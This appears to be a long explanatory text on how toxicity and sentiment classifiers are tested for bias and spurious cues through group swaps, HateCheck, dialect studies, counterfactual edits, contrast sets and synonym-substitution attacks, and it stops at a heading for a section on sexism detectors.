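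- The BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. All four pairs are in the right order, so it is 1.

The ordinary AUC for all eight comments looks good at 15/16, or 0.94, but the low BPSN AUC shows that harmless comments about gay people score too high. No threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment scored 0.6 also catches the harmless one scored 0.7.

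Borkan and colleagues compared the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless text. On template sentences, the first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", meaning that a harmless sentence containing the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. In the sixth version, the AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay", and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". The subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for all three words in both versions, so the first version could already separate toxic from harmless sentences about the same group.

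Both versions of the model showed more bias on real comments than on the templates. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments and had people mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them. Raters judged 28% of the comments about homosexuality toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The sixth version did better on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its harmless text, but had changed much less over comments of all lengths. Even among the short comments, scores did not improve for some groups, such as black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no text.

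### Swapping the group

Real comments about different groups also differ in their other content, so changing only the group's name in a comment isolates the name's effect. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), Garg, Perot and colleagues call their version of this invariance test counterfactual token fairness.

The tester finds comments that contain a term from a list of identity terms, then makes copies x′ of each comment x, replacing the term with another from the list in each copy. The classifier f scores the original and its copies. The gap for a comment is the mean of |f(x) − f(x′)| over its copies, and the classifier's overall gap is the mean of these gaps over all comments.

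The baseline model, a neural network trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" lowered the score to 0.02 with "straight", 0.04 with "Christian", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.46 with "Muslim", an average gap of 0.78. Most comments contain more evidence of whether they are toxic than this four-word sentence does. On short harmless comments from another forum, with 35 identity terms, the model's overall gap was 0.140.

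Garg and colleagues tried three remedies. "Blindness" replaces every listed term with the same placeholder before the classifier processes the comment. Augmentation adds edited copies to the training data with the original label. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a comment and its edited copy get different scores. Garg and colleagues also measured the gap for terms they left out of the training list.

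| Gap on harmless comments | Terms used in training | Terms left out |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing (strongest setting) | 0.002 | 0.076 |

None of the remedies noticeably lowered the ordinary AUC, but none helped much with terms that were not on the list. Blindness also shows that a classifier can pass an invariance test and still flag harmless sentences. It gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, 0.61, so the pair passes the test, but a threshold of 0.5 would now flag both.

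### Swaps that change the meaning

Some swaps change the correct label. "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier should score them differently, and forcing it to score them alike could leave the more vulnerable group with less protection.

They reasoned that replacing one group's name with another's rarely makes a harmless comment toxic, so they concentrated on the gap for harmless comments. If a comment is toxic only because it applies a stereotype to one group, most swaps remove the toxicity. They acknowledged exceptions, such as a harmless mention of "black power", which becomes toxic when "white" replaces "black".

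Among toxic comments containing identity terms, the model with the strongest logit pairing missed 83 that the baseline had caught and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, compared with none of the 20. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve the problem. Training still pushed the network's internal representations of the terms close together, so the scores of toxic comments also stopped depending on the term.

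*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2020) requires equal outputs only when the edited sentence means something similar to the original. That is the right condition, but applying it requires measuring similarity of meaning, which is difficult.

### Putting many names into real comments

Names of individuals can also affect a score. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) reports that a toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90. The score was 0.80 when the name was changed to Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna.

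They took 1,000 real comments from each of four collections: Facebook comments on politicians, Facebook comments on other public figures, Reddit, and a fitness forum. Each comment contained "he", "she" or a similar pronoun, which they replaced in turn with each name on a list of controversial people, chosen by how often Wikipedia's editors had changed the pages about them. Starting from pronouns avoids a selection problem, since comments that already name someone may be unusual in ways related to that person.

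With x for the original comment and xₙ for the copy containing the name n, they computed:

- score sensitivity, the mean of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments, which gives the average effect of one name;
- score deviation, the standard deviation of a comment's scores across all the names, averaged over comments;
- score range, the highest score minus the lowest across all the names, averaged over comments.

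For the four singers, the range is 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21 and the standard deviation is about 0.08. Across the real comments, the toxicity model's scores had an average range of 0.10 to 0.12, depending on the collection, and an average standard deviation of 0.02. Scores changed more for comments that originally scored low than for those that scored high (the correlation was −0.48). In the Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. A sentiment model had ranges of 0.36 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was more sensitive to names than the toxicity model, even when those ranges are halved to account for its wider scale.

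Most of these shifts are small, but they can change the label of a comment that scores close to the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore compared the comments originally labelled toxic with those labelled toxic after a name was inserted. Their label distance is the share of comments in the two sets that appear in only one of them. If ten comments are labelled toxic at first, and inserting a name removes one and adds another, two of the eleven comments appear in only one set, so the distance is 2/11, or about 0.18. They found distances between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold.

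They take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. That estimate is probably too high, because in the example a distance of 0.18 comes from losing one comment in ten. The comparison is also between a pronoun and a name, so it includes any effect of naming somebody. The score range excludes that effect because it compares names with one another.

Names can carry meaning too. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different toxicity scores. They argue that trends over a large and varied collection are still informative. That is reasonable for an average over 1,000 comments, but the average doesn't show whether a name should change the score of any single comment.

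### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) combines swaps of this kind with edits that change the correct label. The researchers based its 29 functional tests, each covering one kind of sentence, on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hate speech, and eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble it, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". The researchers wrote 3,901 cases about seven groups and had five annotators label each one. They removed 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases built from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

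They tested two BERT models and two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the share of correct answers on some of the tests for one of the BERT models and both commercial systems.

| Accuracy (%) | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: "I hate [group]" and similar | 88.6 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Harmless: neutral statements naming a group | 20.6 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
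| Harmless: positive statements about a group | 21.7 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless: negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Harmless: condemning hate while quoting it | 26.6 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Harmless: swearing about nothing in particular | 99.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Perspective handled neutral mentions of groups fairly well but misclassified nearly half of the positive ones. It also flagged most comments that objected to hate. One interviewee had complained that moderation systems flag users who quote abuse to call it out. Harmless swearing caused almost no errors, so Perspective was not simply reacting to rude words.

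SiftNinja has the best scores on every test of harmless comments in the table because it flags almost nothing. It is the worst detector of the three, but it would rank first if only those tests were run.

HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse of people for belonging to a protected group, which is narrower than Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. That difference may explain some of Perspective's errors on other tests, but it does not explain its 3.8% score on sentences like "No [group] deserves to die", which are neither hateful nor rude.

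### When the annotators' labels carry the association

Dialect can also raise a comment's toxicity score, even when the comment names no group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English, the second sentence means the same as the first and is not offensive.

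They looked for the cause in two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A model estimated from the words of each tweet how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the annotators' label "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly labeled as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the second collection, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for African American English and 4.5% for white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

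The false positive rates probably understate the problem, because a flag counts as an error only if the annotators had labeled the tweet inoffensive. If they mistook harmless dialect for abuse and the classifier flags it too, the flag counts as a true positive.

To find out whether the annotators made such mistakes, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions. A control group saw only the tweet, a second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers in the control group answered that the tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for workers shown the dialect and 30.1% for those told the race.

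The labels depend on what annotators know about the author. It is less clear whether the lower figures are more accurate, because the instructions in the second and third conditions also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have answered to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Perspective's scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two hate speech collections, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. Researchers had gathered the first collection by searching for terms from a list of hate speech, so it over-represents the words that classifiers wrongly rely on.

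### Relabelling and rebalancing

The Wikipedia comments and the tweets have different faults, and a repair for one does little for the other.

In the Wikipedia data, the comments containing "gay" that were labeled toxic presumably were toxic, since people do use the word as an insult. Better annotators would confirm most of those labels, and the toxic share of comments with the word would stay near 58%. The data had too few harmless uses of the word, and on the rounded figures above, adding about 3,200 would bring the share down to 9.6%. Another way to rebalance the data is to weight the existing examples differently in training. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) does this by treating the problem as selection bias, and its method needs only a list of identity terms.

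If annotators wrongly mark 40 of 100 harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, then having them label another thousand such tweets would add 400 more wrong labels at the same rate. Adding text known to be harmless would weaken the link between dialect and label, but the 40 errors would stay in the training data. The test data would contain the same kind of error, so a classifier would be marked wrong for correctly passing a harmless tweet. The tweets need new labels from annotators who know the dialect, or at least know that they are reading it.

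A collection can have both faults. A perturbation test cannot show which are present, because the score rises after the edit in either case. To choose a repair, developers have to look at the training data and how people labelled it.

### Negative wording on GitHub

Detectors trained for narrower settings still flag too many harmless comments. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) studied conversations on GitHub, where programmers develop software together and often write harshly about code without attacking anyone. The researchers trained ToxiShield, a recent BERT-based detector for software discussions, with its makers' code and data, and tested it on 5,000 conversations they had checked by hand. Its F1 for the toxic class was 0.148. It often flagged isolated frustration or negative wording without regard to the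 rest of the conversation.

Only 197 of the 5,000 conversations were toxic. The F1 and the accuracy of 84.3% imply that the detector flagged about 720 conversations, of which about 70 were toxic. Its false positive rate was therefore around 14%, and because toxicity was so rare, false flags far outnumbered correct ones. The explanation about negative wording comes from reading the errors. Rahman and colleagues did not edit any conversations to test whether milder wording would change the output, so this explanation is less secure than the results for "gay" or "straight".

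### The end of Perspective

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool like it. Many researchers already ask large language models to label toxicity instead.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques of it. Of the others, 83 evaluated it as a baseline model, in some cases against labels for something other than toxicity, such as offensive language or hate speech. Fifty measured toxicity in online discussions, 29 filtered the training data of language models, and 61 evaluated the output of language models. Perspective could therefore filter a model's training data and then give that model a good safety score, making the same errors both times.

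Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model from time to time without publishing a list of changes or letting researchers stay on an earlier version. In a 2023 study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and others rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known toxicity benchmark. The newer scores may well have been better, but researchers who compared a new model's score with a published one could not tell how much of the difference came from changes to Perspective.

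Researchers outside Jigsaw could measure disparities in Perspective's scores but could not explain them. One study found that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Others found that it over-flags African American English. Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data or how, so nobody outside the company can establish whether the dialect problem comes from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts, and therefore whether relabelling or rebalancing would fix it. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw published more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs, and that the long list of known faults is not evidence that Perspective was worse than the competing tools.

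Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can keep studying it. But a perturbation test needs scores for newly edited sentences, which the archive doesn't contain. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the versions of the model for each language and its annotation guidelines.

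## Film reviews rewritten to reverse their verdict

Most tests of toxicity detectors change something that should not affect the label, such as the name of a group. The best-known work on edits that should reverse the label uses film reviews. The task is sentiment classification, in which a program decides whether the reviewer liked the film. Film reviews suit the method because almost anyone can turn a negative review into a positive one, and the plot, cast and genre can stay the same when the verdict changes.

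### Instructions to the editors

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) drew 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, from IMDb, a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews. They excluded the longest fifth of the collection to keep the work manageable. They paid crowdworkers 65 cents per rewrite to revise the reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

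A negative review might read, "This horror film on an oil rig has a lazy script and a predictable ending, and its ninety minutes felt like three hours." An editor might change it to, "This horror film on an oil rig has a clever script and a shocking ending, and its ninety minutes felt like thirty." The second text is a counterfactual version of the first, roughly what the reviewer would have written about the same film if they had enjoyed it. Researchers create counterfactually augmented data by adding such edited copies, with their new labels, to the training data.

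Two workers edited each review. The researchers read the results, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one edited version of each review. That left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. Many edits replaced or inserted adjectives, but workers also changed star ratings, put words in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, and recast statements as unmet expectations, such as changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

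There is usually more than one way to reverse a review. Kaushik and colleagues compared where two editors had changed each review. Out of the positions that either editor had changed, the share that both had changed was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16.2% for the longest. An edited review therefore shows one set of changes that is enough to reverse the verdict, but other words may matter just as much.

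### Training on one version and testing on the other

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the original reviews, the revised reviews, and both together. The table gives the accuracy of two of them. The linear classifier is a support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, gives each word a single weight.

| Training reviews | Linear, on originals | Linear, on revised | BERT, on originals | BERT, on revised |
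|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both together (about 3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier trained only on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones, and doubling the number of originals hardly helped. Training on both kinds raised its accuracy on revised reviews to 87.3%, but its accuracy on originals was 1.4 points lower than when it was trained on the same number of unedited reviews. BERT trained only on originals was just five points less accurate on revised reviews than on originals. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's earlier training on a much larger collection of text had exposed it to writing in which the spurious patterns did not hold.

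The weights of individual words explain much of the linear classifier's failure. It treated words such as "romantic", "life", "my" and "will" as strong signs of a good review, and words such as "horror", "script", "minutes" and "jesus" as strong signs of a bad one. Suppose that 100 of the original reviews contain "horror" and 70 of those are negative. Editors leave the word in when they reverse the verdicts, so 70 of the 100 revised versions are positive. A classifier trained only on the originals learns that "horror" is a bad sign, and one trained only on the revised versions makes the opposite mistake. In the combined data, the word appears in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, so it carries no weight. "Terrible" keeps its weight because editors delete it from bad reviews and insert it into good ones. Kaushik and colleagues found that after training on their combined data, "horror",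 "romantic" and the others no longer predicted the verdict.

The researchers also deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, leaving only text that fits either verdict. A linear classifier trained on the remaining text scored 57.8% on ordinary reviews, so the words that editors leave alone do weakly predict the verdict. BERT, trained the same way, scored 49.2%.

Across the five classifiers and three other sources of text, training on a mixture of original and edited reviews gave higher scores than training on originals alone in 14 of 15 comparisons. With about 3,400 training reviews in each case, BERT trained on the mixture scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% for BERT trained on originals. The scores were 82.9% and 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% and 85.3% on Yelp reviews. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so a classifier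 trained on both might learn a separate rule for each kind instead of a better rule for all reviews, but the results on other sources count against this. Other researchers have since tried edited data on detectors of sexism and hate speech, and swapped words to train detectors of slanted news.

### Contrast sets

A year before *Competency Problems*, some of the same researchers proposed using human edits for testing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who build a dataset take examples from its test portion and edit them in small ways that usually change the correct label. An original and its edited versions make up a contrast set. A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it labels every member correctly:

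consistency = share of sets C(x) for which f(x′) = y′ for every x′ in C(x), and f(x) = y for the original

High consistency is hard to achieve, especially on larger sets. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, scores 81% on pairs and 59% on sets of five.

Gardner and colleagues rewrote the same 488 test reviews that Kaushik's crowdworkers had edited. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the new versions. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the new versions were no harder to understand. BERT's consistency, the share of pairs in which it classified both versions correctly, was 77.8%. It made a mistake in the other 22.2%, which is almost exactly the sum of its two error rates (6.2% and 15.8%), so it hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong. Since the two versions have opposite labels, getting only one wrong means giving both the same verdict,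 which BERT did for more than a fifth of the reviews.

On most of the nine other datasets that Gardner and colleagues tested, the models' scores fell further. On DROP, a set of questions that require arithmetic on the facts in a passage, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. In another test, a program had to work out the grammar of sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, "with" belongs to "demanded". The program got both versions right in only 17.3% of the pairs. It seems to have tended to give the same reading for each combination of words, whatever came after "with".

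The editors wrote their changes without checking how any model responded, because a set built around one model's mistakes might be unfair to that model and too easy for others. The work was slow, taking three people about 70 hours for 588 film reviews, or about seven minutes each. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A low score reveals a fault, but a model can score well and still have one, because nobody can write every possible edit.

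### Synonyms chosen by a program

Programs can edit text much faster, and many of them replace words with synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built one of the best known, TextFooler. It searches for a version of a text that keeps the meaning but changes the classifier's output, which researchers call an adversarial example. The program needs only the classifier's outputs, and it works in steps:

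1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's output changes, then ranks the words by their influence.
2. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 candidates whose vectors (lists of numbers that represent how a word is used) are close to that of the original.
3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that make the whole sentence too dissimilar, according to a second program that compares sentences.
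4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDb reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. A different neural network's classification of one film review changed from negative to positive when "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully".

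TextFooler tried over a thousand versions of an average review and kept the one that worked, so the 13.6% does not mean that BERT would misjudge most reviews if they had been worded slightly differently. On a set of single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words, chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. A search like TextFooler's estimates how often some damaging edit exists, whereas an invariance test estimates how often a classifier reacts to an edit chosen in advance.

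A changed output is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. Jin and colleagues checked this on 100 film-review sentences. Human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time, and rated their similarity at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers acknowledged some errors in the altered sentences, such as "testify the ransom money" for "show the ransom money".

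Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, think the question about similarity was too lenient, because people may call two sentences similar if they differ by only a few words. They instead asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum, and those of an older program averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after editing than before in half of TextFooler's texts. In one review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also consider the edited review negative.

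Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that its edits kept the meaning, and made it reject any edit that added a grammatical error. Its success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDb, and by at least 71 percentage points on each of five datasets. Some of the lost successes were valid, since strict thresholds also exclude some good synonyms, but the original success rates clearly overstate how often BERT made a mistake. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several such programs and likewise found that most fooled the classifiers but often wrote unnatural text and did not properly preserve the original label.

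The benefit of training on these edits is also in doubt. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data, keeping the original labels, and its accuracy under attack on the film-review sentences rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment over five runs and found no significant change with either the original or the stricter program. If an edit replaces "riveting" with "baffling" and the label stays positive, the training data contain a mislabeled example.

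### Whether the text causes the label

Invariance tests and edited training data both need a person or program to write the edits. Veitch and colleagues asked what could be done without edits. They call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a property Z, such as a film's genre, if it would pass every possible invariance test for Z. Researchers cannot check this directly in ordinary data, because nobody has written the same review for the same film in another genre. But they can check for some consequences of invariance, which depend on how the texts and labels came about.

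With a star rating, the label causes the text: the reviewer has an opinion of the film and writes a review to express it. With votes on whether a review is helpful, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant classifier f must satisfy one of two conditions:

- If the label Y causes the text X, then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Among reviews with the same true verdict, the classifier's outputs must be spread in the same way for every genre.
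- If the text causes the label, and Z and Y are linked only because they share a common cause, then f(X) ⊥ Z. The outputs must be spread in the same way for every value of Z over all the texts together.

The first condition also applies if the text causes the label but the link comes from how people selected the data, provided the link is purely spurious.

Suppose that 70 of 100 comedy reviews are positive, but only 30 of 100 horror reviews are. A perfect classifier calls 70% of the comedy reviews positive and 30% of the horror reviews. It meets the first condition because it calls every positive review positive in both genres, but it violates the second because its outputs differ between genres. If it had to call the same share of each genre positive, it would make at least 40 errors in the 200 reviews.

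The opposite mistake is possible with helpfulness votes. Suppose book buyers write more cheerful reviews than clothes buyers and also vote "helpful" more readily. Suppose too that thoroughness makes a review helpful, and that cheerful and gloomy reviews are equally thorough. A classifier that scores only thoroughness then gives both kinds the same distribution of scores, as the second condition requires. But among the reviews voted helpful, the gloomy ones are more thorough on average, because more of them were judged by clothes buyers, who are less generous with their votes. The classifier rightly gives them higher scores, which violates the first condition.

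Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a penalty added to BERT's training loss. In one experiment on Amazon clothing reviews, they planted a cue by marking the words "the" and "a" in a way that correlated with the star rating. Reversing the marks changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews under the right penalty and for at least 2.8% under the wrong one. In another experiment, the classifier had to tell from a review whether the product was clothing, and the reviewer's sentiment was the irrelevant cue. The first condition applies here because the category causes the text. Training with the second condition's penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than training with no penalty.

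The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because they concern groups of texts. A classifier could meet them on average and still change its output when somebody edits a particular review. Invariance can also discard useful information. If enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews, their tone makes those reviews more helpful, but a classifier invariant to tone has to ignore the extra detail.

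Edited data like the data Kaushik and colleagues collected removes the need to choose between the two conditions. Once every review has a copy with the same genre and the opposite verdict, genre and verdict are unrelated in the combined data, so a classifier that meets the first condition on that data also meets the second.

### What the editors leave alone

The same balancing can remove evidence that a classifier needs. "Horror" loses its weight because editors never change it, and so does any relevant word they leave unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference. A premise mentions two children eating a pizza, and an editor turns the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two"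 now appears once with each label. A model trained on many such pairs learns to rely on the verb and ignore the number, and then fails on a pair in which "two" becomes "three".

One proof uses a simple linear model with several relevant features and some spurious ones. If the edits change all the relevant features, the model learns to use exactly those. If the edits change only some of them, the rest look as irrelevant as the spurious ones. Under the proof's assumptions, the model ends up further from the ideal than one trained without edited data whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

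The experiments used two collections of edited text: the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had produced from SNLI, and a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Neither collection contained film reviews. Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set contained 1,400 sentence pairs, half of them edited. The table gives accuracy on three types of edit.

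| Training pairs | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| With replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| With inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| With replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type but often reduced it on others. Training on insertions did the most harm and lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases carried over better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many replaced words. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the amount of data fixed.

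With all types of edit combined, training on edited pairs worked better than training on the same number of unedited ones only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Larger unedited sets contain more kinds of relevant evidence, whereas workers editing quickly tend to repeat the same few changes. Stronger models also gained less from edited pairs. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% after training on edited pairs and 59.7% after training on unedited ones, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited pairs and 73.8% with unedited ones.

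Editors can even strengthen a spurious correlation. Crowdworkers had used "not" in too many of SNLI's contradictions, and the workers who edited the pairs used it even more. Joshi and He tested models on pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction. On the stress test in which every hypothesis ends "and false is not true", models trained on edited pairs scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on unedited pairs. On natural MNLI pairs, they scored 55.7% with edited training data and 63.3% with unedited data.

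In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared equal amounts of augmented and unaugmented data and found that models trained on the augmented data generalized no better. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, they see no obvious reason to collect edited examples for training, though they still recommend them for testing.

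These results are hard to reconcile with the 14 wins in 15 that Kaushik and colleagues reported for sentiment. The length of the texts may partly explain the difference. Changing one word can reverse the label of a sentence pair, but a film review usually gives several reasons for its verdict. The editor of the invented review has to change the script, the ending and the sense of time to keep it coherent, which leaves fewer relevant words unchanged. The training sets for sentiment were also small, with about 3,400 reviews, and edited data may lose its advantage for sentiment too as the sets grow. If editors of slanted news always tone down the same few verbs, a detector trained on their edits may stop responding to everything else.

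### Edits written by language models

Language models can write edits more cheaply than crowdworkers, and the edits need not be small. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a model rewrite film reviews while keeping only some of the original content. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers on other kinds of review, and in some settings it helped more than training on human edits.

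More recent methods instruct a large language model to reverse the label. *SALAD* (2025) does this for sentiment and sexism, telling the model which words to change based on the parts of speech that most affect a classifier's accuracy. A single attempt often fails, so *iFlip* (2026) gives the language model feedback and lets it try again. On average across its datasets and models, this nearly doubled the share of edits that flipped the label, compared with methods that make one attempt. If an edit fails to reverse the verdict but is added to the training data with the opposite label, it does the same damage as a bad synonym added with the original label.

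Checking edits before training on them seems to help. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) deals with reviews that praise one thing and criticise another, such as a restaurant's food and its service. An edit has to reverse the opinion of one without changing the opinion of the other. On pairs of original and edited reviews, a classifier trained on unedited data scored 62.8%. Adding edits from a plain prompt to the training data raised this to 68.7%, and adding edits that had passed a set of checks raised it to 74.6%. With the checked edits, accuracy on ordinary reviews rose only slightly, from 87.2% to 88.4%.

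Whether edits help still depends on the task. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested classifiers trained with edits that language models wrote in several languages, using counterfactual examples that people had annotated. The edits generally helped on SIB200, a set of sentences sorted by topic. On natural language inference, they made the classifiers less robust in English, but edits in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

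Edits written by language models can also help test whether film-review classifiers still depend on words like "horror". Ravuru and Srivastava found no pattern that their sentiment classifiers exploited, and retraining against patterns that merely correlated with the verdict did not help. These results fit the small drop that Kaushik and colleagues saw for BERT. But BERT gave the same verdict to both versions of a fifth of the reviews in the contrast sets. Ravuru and Srivastava tested patterns simple enough to write as one line of code, and BERT's remaining mistakes may have no cause that simple.

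Another use of edits leaves the classifier as it is. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, have a language model write a version of each incoming text for every value of a cue, run the classifier on all of them, and average the outputs. They assume, as with film ratings, that the label causes the text. Each version's log-odds are then the ideal log-odds, which ignore the cue, plus a constant for the cue's value s:

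λ(s) = log [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)]

λ is log 4 for the politician Harlow, who is named four times as often in biased sentences as in neutral ones, and 0 for a politician named equally often in both, say Brandt. If the rest of a sentence puts the odds of bias at 1 to 3, the classifier gives the Harlow version a probability of 0.57 and the Brandt version 0.25. The average is 0.41 whichever name the sentence originally contained, so the classifier no longer flags it, though 0.41 is still higher than the ideal 0.25. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with equal weights always ranks texts in the same order as the ideal classifier, and so gives the same AUC, but that the probabilities are generally wrong.

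The probabilities are correct only if the weights reflect how often each name appeared with similar content in training. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability that the classifier, itself a large language model, assigns to each version of the text. They use equal weights when their checks suggest that the estimates are unreliable. In tests of six language models on two text classification benchmarks, this method beat others that need no retraining, and in many cases it came close to models retrained on balanced data. It works only for cues that someone has already identified, and the proofs assume that the language model changes only the cue.

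## Sexism detectors tested against psychological questionnaires

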